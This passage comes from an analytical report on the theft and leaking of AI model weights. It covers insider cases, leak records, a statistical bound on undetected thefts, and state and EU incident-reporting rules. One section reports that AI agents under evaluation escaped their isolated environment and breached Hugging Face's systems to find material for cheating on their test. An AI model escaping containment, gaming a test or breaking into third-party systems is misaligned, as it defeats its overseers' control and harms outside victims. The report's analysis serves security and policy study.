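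His case is still relevant to protecting weights because he used access that Google had given him for his job, and companies cannot keep all their employees out of the systems those employees maintain. To guard against him, Google relied mainly on monitoring, his employment contract and, towards the end, a signed promise. He got round all of them for a time.

#### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power.

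Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He held that the evidence did not establish what Ding knew or intended regarding the Chinese government between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files. The talent plan application dates from late 2023, so it was weak evidence of his purpose a year earlier.

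On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also spend two years under supervision after his release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

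Ding has appealed. The US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His remaining convictions are for theft, so news reports that still call him a convicted spy are out of date.

### xAI's claims against a former engineer

Other accusations against insiders have not reached a criminal verdict. In a civil lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models, copied confidential material before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI also said he had recently sold about $7 million of its stock.

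Lawsuits like this are weak evidence of whether the files included weights. A company that sues over trade secrets usually describes them in general terms, because a detailed public description would reveal some of them. "Confidential information about Grok" could refer to a slide presentation, source code or a checkpoint. No copy of Grok's weights is known to have surfaced from the alleged theft, but someone who took them to help a competitor would have no reason to post them online.

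If xAI's allegations are accurate, the case resembles Ding's. Both men worked on the technology they allegedly took, and both had another employer or company in mind. When a leaker gives a model away, as the Mistral customer's employee did, the leak becomes known. But an employee who wants to use secrets in a new job has good reason to keep quiet, so the company has to rely on its own records to discover the theft.

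### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group of unauthorised people had been using it since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. They had got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors, with help from a person who worked for a contractor.

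That was 7 April, so by Bloomberg's account the unauthorised use had lasted about two weeks. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had found no evidence that the activity had affected its own systems.

The group could send the model requests and read its answers, but is not reported to have had the weights. This was therefore closer to using a stolen API key than to copying a checkpoint, and Anthropic could end it by closing the access. Until then, despite the restriction, these users had access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the general public. They reportedly wanted to try new models and had not used it for hacking.

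The incident is better evidence about the risk of outside access than about the security of Anthropic's weights. Mistral, by contrast, had sent its early customers the model file itself, so misconduct by a customer's employee put the model permanently out of Mistral's control.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems to find material that would help them cheat on the test. OpenAI had put the agents in what it called a highly isolated environment, but they got out and reached the internet.

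OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, though its co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* gives both companies' statements.

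The agents reached the production database that supports Hugging Face's live service. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and credentials but does not mention private model repositories, so it is not established that the agents reached any. It was possible, because Lasso's earlier work with exposed tokens had shown that the right credential can open private models there. But the theft of credentials does not show which repositories they could open or whether the agents tried.

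The agents were looking for test answers, which may explain why they took what they did. A human thief with the same access might have searched for valuable models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that such breaches were already possible with technology available outside the leading laboratories. Tolmo builds hacking agents, so he had an interest in the claim.

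Public accounts of the escape do not report that any of OpenAI's own weights left the company. They describe the agents moving through OpenAI's research environment to reach the internet, which was a serious failure, but they do not report that weights were stored there. Escaping a test computer does not by itself give an agent a copy of its own weights, because the model that generates its commands can run on a separate server.

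### How the incidents became public

In four of the five cases, the public first learned of the incident from someone other than the company whose secrets, model or agents were involved. In OpenAI's case, that was Hugging Face, the victim.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum | Early 2023 | July 2024 | New York Times |
| Ding's copying at Google | May 2022 to December 2023 | March 2024 | US Justice Department |
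| xAI's files (alleged) | Mid-2025 | August 2025 | xAI's lawsuit |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | July 2026 | Hugging Face |

The New York Times, the Justice Department and Bloomberg disclosed three of these incidents. Hugging Face's announcement counts as a fourth outside disclosure because it came before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Only xAI made its own loss public, which it had to do to sue.

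The delays had different causes. Google did not learn of most of Ding's uploads until the end of 2023, and the case then stayed secret for two more months during an FBI investigation that publicity might have harmed. OpenAI knew about the forum intrusion by April 2023 and kept it from the public for about 15 months without involving the FBI. The Hugging Face breach became public within days, partly because the victim was a separate company with its own users to warn. In *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Combs (2026) still found people calling for "more transparency" from OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment.

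Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Reuters that AI laboratories and government evaluators had no adequate way to contain such agents, monitor them and alert the people they harmed. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said companies should be required to disclose security incidents. A theft of weights could be easier to keep quiet than the Hugging Face breach, because there might be no outside victim to announce it. The first reason OpenAI's executives gave for their silence in 2023 was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. A company could give the same reason for not disclosing the theft of a checkpoint.

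## What the public record can and cannot show about frontier security

Six leaks of model weights are documented well enough to compare, and there is no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model. The lack of a confirmed theft is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would be likely to become public.

### The confirmed leaks compared

The table leaves out Stable Diffusion 1.5 and WizardLM-2 because their makers chose to publish them, and gpt-oss because there is no sign that working weights circulated early. It also leaves out the private Microsoft model that Lasso Security downloaded to demonstrate a flaw.

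| Date | Model | Who held the copy | Control that failed | Skill needed | Release already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | About 1,000 approved researchers | Vetting and trust | Copying a file | Yes, within days |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image models | The developer | Access to a private code repository | Unknown, perhaps only a stolen password | No |
| March 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, number unknown | Vetting and a licence | Making a torrent | No |
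| July 2023 | SDXL 0.9 | Approved academics | Vetting and a licence | Copying a file | Yes, within weeks |
| January 2024 | "miqu" | An early-access customer | Trust in the customer, probably with a contract | Uploading a file | No |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Probably Meta or a launch partner | Apparently a privacy setting | Finding the page in time | Yes, the next day |

Authorised recipients were probably responsible for four of the six leaks. The evidence is stronger for miqu and LLaMA than for Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, where the main reason to suspect recipients is that they had the files. Only the NovelAI leak began with a break-in, and Llama 3.1 405B seems to have leaked through a careless upload.

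In half of the cases, the developer was about to publish the same model or a slightly better version. Only the NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu leaks exposed weights that the developer meant to keep secret. One was a break-in and the other two came from recipients, but three cases are too few to say which route is more common.

None of the six leaks is known to have required a state's resources. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes a much weaker attacker than a state: a non-state group of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu needed little more than an internet connection. NovelAI's intruder may have been more skilled, but a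 stolen password could have been enough.

The six leaks are therefore almost no help in judging how a frontier company would fare against such a team. The table would look the same whether no such team has tried to steal a leading model, several have tried and failed, or one has succeeded without anyone finding out.

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, could carry them out. These estimates are useful for planning defences, but they rest largely on expert judgement rather than on counts of attempts against AI companies. The newer assessments reported by the Financial Times may have a similar weakness, if Anthropic's objection to them is right. Frameworks such as RAND's security levels set targets for protecting weights but do not measure how often attackers succeed.

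### Why a quiet theft might be missing

In all six cases, strangers ended up with the files. Anlatan announced the NovelAI break-in itself, but copies were soon circulating, so it could hardly have kept the loss secret for long. Someone who posts a model on 4chan wants people to notice, but a thief working for a rival company or an intelligence service has every reason to keep quiet.

A quiet theft might still be discovered if the thief demands a ransom, a competitor releases a product whose weights match the stolen ones, or an accomplice talks. Linwei Ding drew Google's attention by appearing at an investor conference, which a more careful thief would have avoided.

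The record also overrepresents models that their developers had shared widely. This is partly because sharing is risky, but the number of leaks does not show how risky unless we also know how many models companies sent to researchers or customers without a leak. The language models that Meta shared before LLaMA, for example, are not known to have leaked. Companies rarely publish how many customers hold their weights, so there is no reliable total to compare the leaks against.

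Popularity also affects the count. LLaMA and miqu attracted attention because hobbyists could run them and wanted to. If someone had posted a hospital's model for reading one type of scan, it might have sat on a forum for years without news coverage. So the record probably misses some public leaks of obscure models, although these matter less for frontier security.

A company can disclose a theft only after discovering it. Google had records of Ding's uploads for months before it understood what they meant. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI named its own agents as the cause of the July 2026 attack days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Nobody is known to have taken weights in that attack, but the order of events suggests that detection is weak.

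A company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep it private. Disclosure could worry customers and investors, lead to lawsuits and reveal to other attackers which method worked. Police may also ask the company to delay disclosure while they investigate. OpenAI's executives chose not to publicly disclose the 2023 intrusion into the company's forum.

Companies can also disclose only part of what happened. In August 2026, Texas congressman Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), neither met the standard of transparency set in the request. Casar is not a neutral judge of answers to his own questions, but the companies had little to gain from answering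 in full, even though the incidents were already public.

### How much the silence is worth

A short calculation can set an upper limit on the rate of theft. Let r be the average number of thefts per company per year, and N the number of company-years observed. Five companies watched for four years make 20 company-years. Let d be the chance that someone detects a theft and makes it public.

The expected number of publicly known thefts is then r × d × N. If thefts happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of hearing about none at all is e^(−rdN), from the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare events. To find the 95 percent upper bound, set that chance equal to 5 percent:

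e^(−rdN) = 0.05

rdN = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/(dN)

If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no reports at all would have been less than 5 percent. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect.

The next table gives the bound for several values of d, and all its inputs are illustrative. Twenty company-years roughly covers a handful of leading developers since about 2022. The 60-company-year column would fit 15 companies watched for four years. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected its rules to cover about 5 to 15 providers.

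| Chance that a theft becomes public (d) | Upper bound, 20 company-years | Upper bound, 60 company-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every theft) | 0.15 per year | 0.05 per year |
| 0.5 | 0.3 per year | 0.1 per year |
| 0.1 | 1.5 per year | 0.5 per year |
| 0.01 | 15 per year | 5 per year |

If every theft became public, 20 company-years without a publicly known theft (five companies over four years) would make it unlikely that a company loses its weights more often than about once in seven years. If each theft had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public (d = 0.1), the same record would be compatible with as many as 1.5 thefts per company per year, or 30 in total, since all 30 would stay hidden about 4 percent of the time.

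These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and a rate of zero would fit the absence of public reports even better. The calculation can only show which rates are implausible given that absence, and it rules out very little when d is small.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one theft has happened and a 50 percent chance that none has. Let d be the probability that a theft would have become public. If d is 1, four years without news should reduce this person's estimate of the chance of a theft to zero. If d is 0.5, the estimate should fall to 33 percent. If d is 0.1, it should fall only to 47 percent, which is barely a change.

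#### What the calculation assumes

The least realistic assumption is that the rate is steady. Leading models have become far more valuable since 2022, which gives thieves more reason to try, while the companies have more money to spend on security, so an average over four years could hide a rise or a fall. Thefts may not be independent either. One group could use the same flaw to get into three companies, and an investigator who found it at one might look for it at the others.

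Delays in disclosure also raise the upper bound. Ding's first uploads and the OpenAI forum breach both took more than a year to become public. If the delay for a theft is 18 months, four years of watching five companies gives only 12.5 useful company-years. The upper bound then rises from 0.15 to 0.24 if every theft eventually becomes public, and from 1.5 to 2.4 if one in ten does.

Using a single value of d also treats very different attackers as if they were the same. Suppose that 80 percent of thefts by criminals become public, because criminals want to sell or ransom what they take, but only 5 percent of thefts by intelligence agencies do. Twenty company-years with no publicly known theft would then imply upper limits of about 0.19 thefts per company per year by criminals and 3 by intelligence agencies. The lack of known thefts is therefore moderately good evidence against frequent thefts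 of the kind that usually become public, but very poor evidence about intelligence agencies, the attackers who worry governments most.

The disclosed breaches alone aren't enough to estimate d, the share of breaches that become public. That also requires the number that stayed secret. The companies may know part of that number, and governments may know another part, but neither has published it.

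If d is 0.1, five companies would have to go 120 years without a known theft to bring the upper bound down to one theft per 20 company-years. If d is 0.9, they would need a little over 13 years. Rules that make thefts more likely to become known would therefore add far more to the evidence than waiting a few more years without a known theft.

### Whether the leaks are relevant to frontier companies

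There is a good argument for setting the six leaks aside when judging frontier security. Meta, Stability AI and Mistral had given complete copies of their models to people outside their companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their models' weights to themselves, so a customer's employee usually has no file to post. Where Google and OpenAI have installed closed models on customers' premises, they or their customers have added protections that the people who applied to Meta for access never faced.

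Leaks should also be less likely when fewer people have access. If 30 trusted employees each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3 percent, compared with 63 percent for a thousand researchers with the same individual risk. Frontier checkpoints are also larger, which should make copying easier to notice.

But outsiders don't know whether only 30 people can read a given checkpoint. The group might include the staff who train the model, the staff who prepare it for customers, and the administrators of the storage and servers. If 300 people had access and each posed the same risk, the chance of a leak would be about 26 percent. Developers also run popular models on many servers, each of which must load the weights, so copies may exist in many places even if customers can't download the model.

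A checkpoint's large size helps protect it only if someone monitors outgoing data. A thief who had 90 days to send out a one-terabyte checkpoint would need an average speed of about 130 kilobytes per second, or roughly one megabit per second. A system that raises an alarm only for sudden large transfers could miss that. A strict limit on all data leaving the machines that hold weights would be a much better defence, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has set one.

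The record can also be read as a warning. Frontier companies that keep their weights from customers still have to trust contractors, cloud providers and large numbers of staff, and the incidents of 2022 to 2026 involved several of these groups. An engineer copied confidential files from Google for about a year. Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment.

The EU code's definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, infiltrators, accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves out. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's measures against these threats include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them. Such checks might keep out an infiltrator, but they would probably not have stopped an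 ordinary employee like the one who leaked miqu.

None of the insider and contractor incidents is known to have exposed weights, which weakens this argument. Many employees need to read design documents, and many contractors need to use a model, but far fewer people should need to open a finished checkpoint as a file, because servers can load it without giving them access to the file. A company could be careless with its documents and still guard its weights well. It could also have been lucky, if the people who got in were looking for something else.

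The leaks from recipients are more directly relevant to plans to give customers or government agencies readable copies of a frontier model, because such plans would recreate the conditions under which LLaMA and miqu leaked.

### Rules that would make thefts visible

Three recent sets of rules require or ask developers to report serious incidents to a government body. They differ most in whether a theft of weights has to hurt someone to count as a serious incident.

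| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| Training threshold, in arithmetic operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| When weight theft is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | As a serious cybersecurity breach |
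| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
| What the public gets | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No requirement to publish incident reports |

#### California

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include accessing, changing or copying out a frontier model's weights without authorisation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). But the definition applies only if the event "results in death or bodily injury", so it would not cover the theft of even the most capable model's weights if no one was hurt.

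The condition is also hard to apply in practice. If someone used stolen weights to hurt people a year after the theft, the developer would have to link the injury to the stolen copy before it knew it had an incident to report, and it would have no logs from that copy. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already count as critical safety incidents.

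The law might treat an AI agent that stole weights differently from a human thief. It separately covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property when a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft if a person did it, or when the model evades its developer's control. Property can be intangible, so a developer whose agent copied out weights worth more than $1 billion might have to report it even if nobody was injured, though a lawyer could argue that the company had not lost property it still possessed. This provision would not apply if a person made the same copy by hand.

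Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee who knew of a concealed theft might be more likely than the company to report it to the state.

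The public would still not see the report, because California's public records law exempts incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Even a count of thefts would help with the calculation above, which does not depend on knowing which company lost its weights. But the count would include only thefts that caused injury or met another part of the definition.

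SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published frameworks, which cover the protection of unreleased weights. This indirectly constrains companies that keep quiet about a failure. A company that knew its protections had failed could still say nothing, but it would have to be careful in any statement about its compliance.

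The law's narrow definition did not cover the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake in the definition, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. OpenAI itself said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

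#### New York

New York nearly had a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 listed theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and "escape" of model weights as reportable incidents, according to National Law Review. It did not require an injury, but the incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could have argued that a particular theft posed no such risk, though that would have been hard to argue for a leading model.

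Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed them into law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the earlier text. The clause on weights now matches California's word for word, including the condition about death or bodily injury. Summaries written before March may therefore describe a duty to report stolen weights that no longer exists in that form.

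The new text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

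Because New York adopted California's wording, a correction in California could matter elsewhere. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), makes the general point that how California implements its law affects AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

#### The European Union

The EU code comes closest to a plain duty to report stolen weights. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved. The code defines exfiltration as access to weights in secure storage, or their transfer out of it, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. A breach could therefore count even if the intruder opened the files but failed to copy them.

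The first report must give the dates, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of the resolution. If developers complied, the AI Office would have better evidence about weight theft than the public has now.

However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by the harm they cause, such as a death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. Under the code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. If a spy secretly copied a company's weights, the company might argue that no serious incident had happened yet.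 The code's explicit mention of weights makes that argument harder for a signatory, but according to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the criteria for reporting serious incidents are still unresolved.

The code does not require anyone to publish these reports, and the AI Office must handle them under the Act's confidentiality rules. Developers publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to deal with the risks. So the code could raise the chance that a regulator learns of a theft without changing the chance that the public does. Outside researchers would still have to use a low value of d in the calculation.

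#### How the known leaks would have fared

The two state laws would not have required a report of any of the six leaks in the first table, even if the laws had existed at the time. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the state laws' threshold, and none of the leaks is known to have resulted in injury. Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded the EU's lower threshold, but its weights were due to become public the next day.

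All three sets of rules are meant to cover today's leading closed models. If an intruder copied one in 2027 and nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft to California or New York. If the developer had signed the EU code and noticed the theft, it would have five days to tell the AI Office, which would keep the report confidential.

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on their defences and on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Full answers would include failed attempts, which the known leaks cannot reveal. The companies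 did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.
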